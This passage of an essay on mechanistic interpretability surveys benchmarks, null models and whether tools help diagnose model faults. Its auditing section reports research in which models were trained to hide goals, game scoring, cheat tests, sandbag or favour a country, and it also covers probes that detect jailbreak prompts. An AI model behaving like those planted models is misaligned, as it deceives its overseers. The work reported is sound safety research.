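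To extend their work to ordinary models, Gao's team trained sparse models alongside them, with translators between the two at every layer. In two early tests, the team changed a readable signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, whose answer shifted in the expected direction. These results are encouraging but fall far short of a diagram of the ordinary model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can explain single weights, as an engineer can explain why a particular resistor has its value. People could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, and far fewer in ordinary ones. Circuit diagrams of sparse models have a more definite set of parts than attribution graphs do, because their nodes and connections belong to the network itself. It is less clear whether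 they have reusable modules. The components that close quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but that task uses only 9 of them, and the other 32 may belong to circuits that nobody has drawn.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Lillicrap and Kording say that understanding requires a compact description, but they don't say how to measure whether a description omits anything important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure this. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less work.

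They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as 37.

One of the proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the input is 12, 40, 7 and 25, it is enough to check simpler inputs that contain only 40, 25 and 12, or only 40, 25 and 7. If the network gets those right, it must also get the original input right. A shorter proof groups the sufficiently small numbers together, since they receive little attention, and assumes that their effect is as harmful as possible.

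| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. This is strong evidence that the explanation captures how the networks work. The third proof is more compact, but its assumptions fit the networks less well. Gross and colleagues confirmed that, among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation generally gave stronger guarantees.

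*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare two explanations of networks that had learned an abstract kind of multiplication. On one example network, a proof based on the new explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while one based on an earlier explanation guaranteed 0%. The earlier explanation left out too much to support a proof, though parts of it may still be true. A diagram with a missing part can look as convincing as a complete one, and here the proof exposed the difference. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

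The difficulty is noise. Anything the explanation leaves out could in principle do harm, so a proof has to assume the worst about it. Suppose that a simplified account of each layer is off by at most 0.01, and that each layer can at most double any error it receives. Then

largest error after a layer = 2 × (largest error before it) + 0.01,

and after ten layers the bound is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error in any one layer. In practice, the errors might mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. One of their shorter proofs bounded a small leftover term too crudely and guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, for networks that were almost always right.

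People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. The recipe treats features as independent and counts their interactions as error. For example, a neuron might turn negative sums into zero. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 3 and 0 for them separately but 1 for them together, so adding the separate outputs gives the wrong answer.

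In a small model that writes children's stories, the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid such interactions. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60% of one layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. So it seems possible to look for parts that interact less, as an engineer would design them to. But the recipe still gives no useful guarantee about a whole model, and it can only prove properties that someone can define exactly, such as "picks the largest number", while a property like "gives good medical advice" is not easy to define.

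### The smallest change that works

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, start from Lazebnik's essay and the microprocessor study. They turn Lazebnik's standard of repair into a definition: someone has reverse-engineered a system if they can write a short program that, for any desired behaviour on an agreed list, outputs the smallest set of interventions that would produce it. Each intervention changes what one part computes at one moment.

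The limit on the program's length rules out storing a simulation and trying everything, so the 6502 simulator alone would not pass. Requiring the smallest change rules out replacing the whole system. In the radio whose coil and capacitor are both 5% too large, a biologist who swaps in standard parts has to replace both, while someone who knows the formula can keep the capacitor and fit a coil of about 190 microhenries.

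One of their examples is a square grid of nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal. In a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, someone can make the message come out at row 700, column 400 by changing 300 nodes in a straight line from there to the diagonal. The same rule works for any destination. A system with a million parts can therefore have a very short description if its arrangement is regular enough, so we cannot tell from size alone whether a neural network has one.

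Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no program can reverse-engineer every possible system in this sense. If a system already behaves as desired, the smallest change is no change. A program that always found the smallest change could therefore tell whether any other program had a given behaviour, and computer scientists have known since the 1950s that this is impossible. The proof applies only to systems with parts that can take infinitely many values. Networks on real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so the result does not rule out a method that works on all such networks. That method might still take far too long to run, as the one-page program for perfect Go would.

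There seems to be a reason to look for the smallest change in an artificial network, although Gurushankar and Grover saw no natural one. They had brains in mind, where every extra intervention may mean more surgery, whereas editing many parts of an artificial network takes little effort. But a developer who retrains a network to correct one behaviour may alter nearly every weight, and can't easily tell what else has changed. A smaller edit is easier to check, although it is not always safer, because a single part, such as the feature for adding 6 and 9, may also be used in computations nobody has examined.

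## Whether interpretability methods find true mechanisms and reject false ones

A circuit diagram of a neural network can be tidy and quantitative but still wrong. Jonas and Kording could see where their methods went wrong because engineers already understood the chip. Interpretability researchers have since tried their own methods on networks and data whose workings they already know. They have also tried them on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, to see whether the methods find mechanisms there too.

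### Circuits known in advance

The surest way to know how a network works is to write it by hand. In 2023 researchers released Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, so its users know which component carries out each line of the program. But because the weights aren't trained, they are unnaturally neat, and a method that succeeds on them might fail on an ordinary network.

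The small transformers in InterpBench, a 2024 collection, get their weights from training, but the training also pushes them to use a circuit that the researchers chose. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the score researchers use to choose between circuits, using ten of these networks and four behaviours of ordinary language models that people had already explained by hand.

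That score, called *faithfulness*, measures how closely the output matches the intact network's when the researcher keeps the circuit running and replaces the signals that reach it from the rest of the network. The replacements can be zeros, averages over many inputs, or values saved from another input. Search programs usually keep or remove connections based on a score of this kind. If a wrong circuit scores higher than the right one, a better search program will find the wrong one more reliably.

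Geng and colleagues made many circuits of equal size by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it. They used new inputs to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact network. The table shows how often, when two altered circuits were compared, the one that agreed with the network less had the better faithfulness score. Each range covers several tasks.

| Replacement for outside signals | Ordinary language models | InterpBench |
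|---|---|---|
| Values from another input | 4–8% of pairs | 1–16% of pairs |
| Averages | 6–25% | 1–22% |
| Zeros | 19–53% | 8–70% |

With zeros, the score sometimes did worse than chance. On one InterpBench network, it ranked an altered circuit above the known one in 72% of comparisons, whereas a coin toss would do so about half the time. On average, those altered circuits agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often than the known one did.

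The comparison is slightly biased against scores that replace outside signals with zeros or averages. Geng and colleagues' test of agreement replaced these signals with values from other inputs, so a score that uses the same replacements will naturally fit it better.

Some of the disagreement is also harmless, because faithfulness compares probabilities and the test of agreement looks only at the top answer. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is

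divergence = sum of p × ln(p/q),

where p is the probability that the network gives to an answer and q is the probability that the circuit gives to it. Suppose, as an illustration, that the network gives two answers 51% and 49%, and the circuit reverses them. The top answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the network gives 95% and 5% and the circuit gives 60% and 40%, the top answer stays the same and the divergence is 0.33. Small reversals of the first kind can't explain a loss of 61 points, though.

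The main cause seems to be the one Gregory described with his howling radio. Replacing the signals from outside the circuit changes the conditions in which its parts work, so a circuit can score well because it happens to suit the replacements. Geng and colleagues took 100 cases in which the score repeatedly led to the wrong choice. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the choice in 96 of them. Because the cases were selected, the result shows that replacements can cause the error, but not how often they do.

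Real searches run into the same problem. The worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13–24% of pairs of circuits that four search programs found in ordinary language models, even with values from other inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that representing the same concept with different but equivalent examples can also produce a substantially different circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says that most search programs offer no rigorous guarantee that their circuits are faithful.

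The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) compares methods mainly on ordinary language models. This makes its tests more realistic than InterpBench's, but nobody knows the right circuits for those models, so MIB has to rank circuits by faithfulness and may rank some wrongly. It also tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons on that test.

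### Chess positions in a list of moves

Games offer a different kind of known answer, because the moves determine the position on the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human games of chess and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces, and linear probes can recover the position from its activity almost perfectly.

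Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder gets no labels, so Karvonen and colleagues wanted to see whether it would discover the position by itself. They listed every fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", which for chess makes 768 facts (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece). Their first measure, *coverage*, finds the one feature that best detects each fact, scores it, and averages the scores. The score is

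F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is how often the fact is true when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the fact is true. The second measure, *board reconstruction*, combines all the features that have a precision of at least 95% for a given fact, and counts the fact as true whenever any of them is active.

| Best result | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
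|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An example shows how reconstruction can be so much better than coverage. Suppose four features each detect a knight on f3, but each does so only alongside a different arrangement of pawns. Each feature is always right when it is active and detects a quarter of the cases, which gives it an F1 of 0.4. Together they detect every knight on f3. So the autoencoder had found most of the position, but had often split one fact among several features.

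The result for random weights is encouraging. For chess, the autoencoder found almost nothing in the untrained network, as it should, because a network has to compute the pieces' current positions from the list of moves and an untrained one has not learned how. The board scores also detected that autoencoders recovered more of the board when the dictionary doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 features, an improvement that made no difference to the usual scores.

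This test is weaker than one against a known circuit. The researchers chose the list of facts, and a low score may only mean that the model groups positions differently. The autoencoders found some features that match a chess player's concepts more than individual squares, including one for any rook that threatens a queen. But finding a feature that detects a knight doesn't show how the model located the knight, or whether the model uses the feature to choose a move.

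### Planted features

Nobody has a list of the facts that a general language model represents, so some researchers generate artificial activity without a network, using features they choose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. They made each snapshot of activity by adding up about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the snapshots, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

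They measured how well the autoencoders reproduced the activity by

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activity),

which is 1 for a perfect copy. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. But three of them had found only 7–9% of the planted features, and the fourth had found 43%. Almost all of these were the most common ones.

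The wrong features can copy activity so well because one feature can replace a combination of planted ones. If one planted feature points east and another points north, their sum points north-east when both are active. An autoencoder with a "north-east" feature can reproduce that sum exactly, using one active feature instead of two. When 3,200 directions share 100 dimensions, there are many such substitutes.

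In a simpler version where all the features were equally common, the type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features for every snapshot recovered 99.9% of them. Another type, which can vary the number more freely, found 3 of the 3,200. So the data contained enough information to recover the features, and a small difference in method determined whether the researchers found them.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made them behave more like concepts. Some features tended to occur together, and others formed hierarchies, so that a feature for "golden retriever", for example, could be active only if "dog" was. The autoencoders had room for only 4,096 features, because real language models probably also have more features than their autoencoders can represent.

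The best type of autoencoder detected its features with an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each of the autoencoder's features to the nearest planted one and averaged over the autoencoder's features, so planted features that it missed did not lower the score. The F1 therefore can't be compared directly with the 7–9% from Korznikov and colleagues, which is the share of planted features that the autoencoder found.

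Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the learned features. One type of autoencoder chooses its features one at a time, picking whichever best fits the activity not yet accounted for. It reconstructed the activity better than any other type but learned worse features. When the researchers made the planted features overlap more, its reconstructions improved further and its features got worse.

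In SynthSAEBench every feature is a simple direction, and sparse autoencoders still made mistakes. That is a good answer to defenders who say the autoencoders do badly on language models because real features may not be simple directions, though an autoencoder with a quarter of the necessary capacity could not have been perfect. Planted features also don't compute anything, so finding them all would show that a method can identify the parts, but not that it can explain how the parts produce a behaviour.

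Researchers can also use planted features to check other tests. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on real language models, includes six measures of overall quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concludes that researchers should stop using two of them. The first starts with a probe that has learned a false clue, such as that all doctors are men, and checks whether removing the features for gender corrects it. The second removes the features most important for recognising one category and checks whether the probes for other categories still work. When these tests removed 500 features at once, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. On planted features, the first test could give lower scores to better autoencoders.

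The second test was also very noisy. In one setting, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin also trained four slightly different autoencoders three times each. On several of the measures, a different autoencoder scored best each time. A researcher who ran such a comparison once could easily have reported a chance result as an improvement. The most reliable measure trains simple classifiers on a few features and averages the results over 113 datasets, whereas an older version used five.

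### Testing a method without knowing the answer

Lindsay warns that in any test of this kind, people who know the answer may rely on that knowledge, as Jonas and Kording did in naming their types of transistor, and wrongly believe that the method led them to the answer. Artificial data also favour the simple kinds of answer that researchers expect, whereas a trained network may use a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

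She therefore wants neuroscientists to try their methods on trained networks that nobody understands yet. They would judge a method by whether it leads to a prediction that they can check with a further experiment. Lindsay grades the possible outcomes, from worst to best:

1. The analysis finds nothing, or nothing that anyone can interpret.
2. It gives the researchers some intuition, but too vague to suggest an experiment.
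3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. The researchers do the experiment and it confirms the idea.

In her example, a network reads handwritten digits through several kinds of visual noise. A form of dimensionality reduction might separate the activity patterns that depend on the digit from those that depend on the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should help the network read the digits. Jonas and Kording found the 6502's clock signal, but the finding did not lead them to any experiment, so it would get a low grade on this scale however accurate it was.

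Researchers who try enough methods on enough networks will have some successes by luck. Lindsay asks them to choose the methods and networks beforehand, perhaps recording the choices in a public register, and to report every failure. She excludes some methods as unsuitable, such as the analysis of brain rhythms. The paper proposes a plan and reports no tests of its own.

Her standard is a good one for studying large language models, where there is no answer to look up. But a confirmed prediction may fit several explanations, and it is weaker evidence if it was unsurprising. A result that a random network would also have produced confirms very little.

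### A random network reads film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether the review was favourable. Many passed the usual threshold for significance, p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

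Some correlations should pass by luck alone. For example, if a researcher checks 20 patterns in each of 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 correlations will pass a threshold of p < 0.05 even if none of them is real. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each correlation needs p < 0.0002. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicts that its own weak correlations would disappear under a correction like this. The analysis of the salmon also lacked such a correction.

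Such a correction does not remove the paper's other finding, that a probe could predict sentiment from the random network's activity better than chance. Random weights scramble a given word the same way each time, so a review that contains "dull" produces different activity from one that contains "superb", and the probe can learn the difference. The activity therefore contains information about sentiment, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment.

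The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small comparison can fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers used 100 random versions of each model.

| What the probe predicted | Result for the trained model |
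|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none reliably beat the random networks |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Only the middle layers reliably beat the random networks |
| Locations of places, from the language model Pythia | The final layers clearly beat the random networks |

For the locations, the random versions kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings.

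BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Individual words may reveal the sentiment so often that the layers can add little. A better test would include sentences like "I expected to hate this, and I was wrong", where individual words don't reveal the sentiment. The chess model's test was better in this respect because individual moves don't reveal the position.

Random weights are only one possible null model. A researcher can also randomise a single block of layers to see what that block contributes, shuffle the labels, or use a copy of the network from partway through training. Many of these take too little compute to justify leaving them out.

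### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A second language model described each sampled feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network.

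A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that the activity entering a layer is a sum of a few features,

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …,

and that the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result is

Wx = c₁(Wf₁) + c₂(Wf₂) + ….

Each feature now points in a new direction, but the same few features are active, and to the same degree. If the input words had this sparse structure, an autoencoder can still find it afterwards. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues ran experiments with small networks which suggest that non-linear steps may make activity sparser, but they do not claim to know which effect matters more in Pythia.

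As a check, they ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each word, so that even a repeated word got a different vector each time. The descriptions then worked no better than chance. The method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it has trouble distinguishing structure in the language from structure the network has learned.

The features did differ in another way. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

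H = −(sum of p × log₂ p),

where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on a token. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random copies it generally stayed lower. "Active on the word Tuesday" is an accurate description that is easy to verify, so a feature like this gets a high score even if the network has done nothing interesting with the word.

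The similarity does not hold in every case. In smaller Pythia models, the descriptions worked less well for the random copies, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference between the trained and random versions of a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that autoencoders have learned something from a trained network, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from one.

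Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In their main comparison, they started the dictionary's directions at random and kept each one's similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones at producing features that a language model could describe (0.87 against 0.90) and at changing one fact in a language model without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

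This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the restriction still left the autoencoders plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the language model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance.

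When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%. Another type's score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, but it still matched its unrestricted counterpart on one probing test, scoring 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The experiment is good evidence that a high probing score means little, but weaker evidence that the autoencoders had learned nothing real. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not the whole approach.

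### When two components do the same job

Random networks can expose a method that finds mechanisms everywhere. They are less help when a trained network does contain a mechanism and several explanations fit it equally well. Suppose, as an illustration, that a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components called p and q, and that

output = max(p, q).

When the input is 1, both components are 1. As with the cash register's two carry mechanisms, removing either one (by setting it to 0) doesn't change the output, so an experimenter may dismiss both. But removing both changes the output to 0.

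A program that searches for circuits makes a different mistake. It may keep p, remove q, find that the output is still always right, and report {p} as the circuit. Another run may report {q}. Each circuit is perfectly faithful and as small as possible. We can't choose between them by testing more inputs, because both always give the right output, or by preferring the simpler one, because they are equally simple.

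*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses such a network and shows that a researcher could settle the matter by setting the input to 0 and forcing one component to 1.

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, p forced to 1 | Input 0, q forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network does | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of {p} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of {q} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of {p, q} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

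Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. Forcing p to 1 gives it the value it would have had with the other input, so this is an interchange intervention, the test used in causal abstraction. In this example, the researcher already knows which two components to test. In a large network, two pathways might be interchangeable for some inputs but not others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish them.

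The problem also occurs in actual networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many remained even when they kept only circuits that were both faithful and minimal. They also found such explanations for random networks.

Interchange interventions have their own weakness. The same paper cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing methods of causal abstraction can, in general, find explanations for random networks. They can do so because they allow overly flexible translations of the network's activity. For example, if a random network's activity is different for every pair of numbers it receives, a long enough lookup table could translate the activity for 4 and 5 as "9", the activity for 3 and 6 also as "9", and so on.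 All of the addition would then be in the translation rather than the network. Researchers can prevent this by allowing only simple translations, but they may then miss a variable that the network represents in a complicated way.

A further difficulty is that language models compensate for damage, which researchers call *self-repair* or the hydra effect. In the max example, the second component was active all along, but in self-repair a backup may do little until the first component fails.

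Suppose a component normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and its backup adds none. When a researcher removes the component, the backup adds 2, so the score falls by only 1. If the researcher also holds the backup at its normal value, the score falls by 3. Both measurements are correct. The first measures how much worse the model does without the component, and the second measures how much the component contributes in normal use. Holding a part at its normal value is easy in an artificial network but very hard in a brain.

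Lesions in animals can be just as hard to interpret. The zebra finches mentioned earlier recovered their song after permanent damage to a brain region, although suddenly silencing that region disrupted it. The region may help produce the song, with the brain later finding another way to do so. Or the region may not produce the song, but the areas connected to it cannot work properly when its signals suddenly stop. We cannot tell from the lesion alone which explanation is right.

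A trained network's weights stay fixed, so it can't recover over several days as a bird can, and any self-repair has to happen within a single run. But the second explanation has a close counterpart in networks. Setting a component to zero may disrupt later components that have never received a zero from it, even if they don't need the information it carries. If this were common, one would expect the poor results that Geng and colleagues got with zeros.

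### How much of this is misuse?

After the dead salmon study, neuroscientists kept using fMRI but improved their statistics. A defender of interpretability could say that its failures are also mistakes that can be corrected. Few careful researchers would now report hundreds of correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, or treat a successful probe as proof that a network uses the information the probe decodes.

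*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers a version of this defence, that better methods will solve each problem as it comes up. It argues that many of the better methods so far, such as limits on how complicated a probe can be, are statistical remedies rediscovered one at a time. It sorts the failures into four kinds, and the defence is stronger for some than for others.

| Kind of failure | Example | Would better practice fix it? |
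|---|---|---|
| Chance and noise | Autoencoder scores that change from one run to the next | Yes, with repeated runs and corrections |
| A claim that goes beyond the measurement | Saying that random BERT understands film reviews because a probe can read their sentiment | Mostly, with null models and more modest claims |
| No explanation of the chosen kind fits | Describing a network by simple directions when its features are not simple directions | It would reveal the problem, but researchers would need a new kind of explanation |
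| Several explanations fit equally well | The circuits {p} and {q} | Not by statistics alone, because it takes new interventions to decide |

The defence applies to much of what went wrong with the film reviews and the autoencoder scores. It also applies partly to the errors that Geng and colleagues found, since researchers can stop replacing signals with zeros. But it doesn't apply to redundancy, because researchers could run every test correctly, repeat it many times and still confidently report {p}. They should report that {p}, {q} and {p, q} all fit the evidence so far.

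The choice among the three explanations can matter even to researchers who judge an explanation by its usefulness. All three predict the same output for every ordinary input, but they imply different ways to stop the behaviour. Someone who believes that the circuit is {p} will disable p, and the network will behave as before.

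## Whether knowledge of the parts lets anyone repair a model

Lazebnik set repair as the standard for biologists. Repairing a neural network means finding out what is wrong and then correcting it without breaking anything else. A method may be good at one of these jobs and little help with the other.

### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, the test that Nanda and colleagues recommended, teams search a model for a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

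That doesn't show how much the tools helped, because a team that used them might have succeeded without them. Testing this would require the same people to search again without the tools, but they would already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of people because it can start every search afresh. They gave each copy of a language model, Llama 3.3, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations, and used a weaker and a stronger kind of training to stop the models from confessing. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. The search counted as a success if any guess was right.

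With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. The table shows the average change in that rate when the agent also had one of five tools that read or alter the model's internal activity.

| How the researchers implanted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
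| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The best tool had a second AI write the beginnings of many different texts and then collected the model's continuations, without examining the model's internals. With this tool the agent succeeded in 58% of searches, perhaps because the models had learned to hide their behaviour when chatting but not when continuing ordinary text.

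Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 searches by chatting, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government.

In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent did not recognize what the feature meant, just as someone unfamiliar with the 6502 might find its read-write signal without recognizing it.

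These planted faults resemble a burnt part more than a mistuned radio, because somebody added one specific thing to a working model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that this kind of training concentrates its changes in a few directions in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults arising from ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. They also cite a game whose result favours access to the internals, because questioning models was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

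### Explaining faults that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that models already had. One model made a mistake in some code, apparently because the names of the function's inputs misled it. If that explanation is right, renaming the inputs should prevent the mistake. An AI investigator tried changes like this, ran the model 30 times on each version of the prompt, and measured how often the behaviour occurred.

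Another AI then read the original conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. In some trials, it could also make five requests to a tool that reads the model's internal activity. The researchers tried three such tools, including a sparse autoencoder, and none improved the predictions.

The tools sometimes gave useful clues. In the coding example, one indicated that the model was probably producing a whole number between the two inputs, which helped explain the mistake. But on other behaviours, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their reports usually included both the behaviour and the suspected cause, already visible in the conversation, but hardly ever indicated whether one caused the other.

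Some of these researchers work at Anthropic, which uses similar tools to assess new models, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They point out that most of the behaviours were simple. Anthropic often assesses something different, such as whether a model knew it was concealing misconduct, and nobody can settle that by rerunning a prompt. Still, they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. When a developer can rerun the prompt, that is a more direct way to find the cause.

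### Detecting harmful requests

A developer may also want to detect problems while a model is in use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users who wanted help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources, including prompts that used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safeguards. They hoped that classifiers using a few meaningful features would pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data.

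An ordinary linear probe did better, and was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single feature could not even fit the training data, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded something relevant.

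The autoencoder's features helped the team find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before comparing the autoencoder with the linear probe. Without the correction, the probe might have relied on the brackets, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. But the team thought simpler methods could probably have found the problem too.

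After this and similar results from other groups, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result shows that an alarm can work without anyone first dividing the model into meaningful parts. It is not evidence against looking inside models, because the linear probe does that too.

### Changing one fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a repairer should first find the faulty part of a model and then work on that part. They used GPT-J, an older language model with 28 layers.

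To find where the model kept a fact, they used activation patching, corrupting a name such as "Space Needle" with noise so that the model no longer predicted Seattle. For each group of layers that they patched, they measured

share restored = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy),

where each p is the probability of "Seattle". In this example the original probability was 92.3%, and the noise reduced it to 0.1%. If restoring some layers raised it to 46.2%, the share would be 0.5, and those layers would seem to carry much of the information.

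They then edited a layer's weights to replace the fact with a false one, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. (Correcting a false fact would work the same way.) If locating a fact helps with editing it, edits should work better in layers that carry more of the information. Across 652 facts, the correlation was close to zero in most layers, and slightly negative, at −0.13, in the layer that people usually edited. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Also accounting for where the fact was stored raised this to 94.8%.

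One reason is that there was little variation left to explain. In every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, the edits achieved over 96% of the possible change, so hardly any could be much better than the rest. But they also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and other ways of editing. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation, about 58.5% on average, and the location of the fact still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The fact's location was also no better at predicting whether an edit would have side effects on similar facts, such as changing what the model said about Marseille after an edit about Paris.

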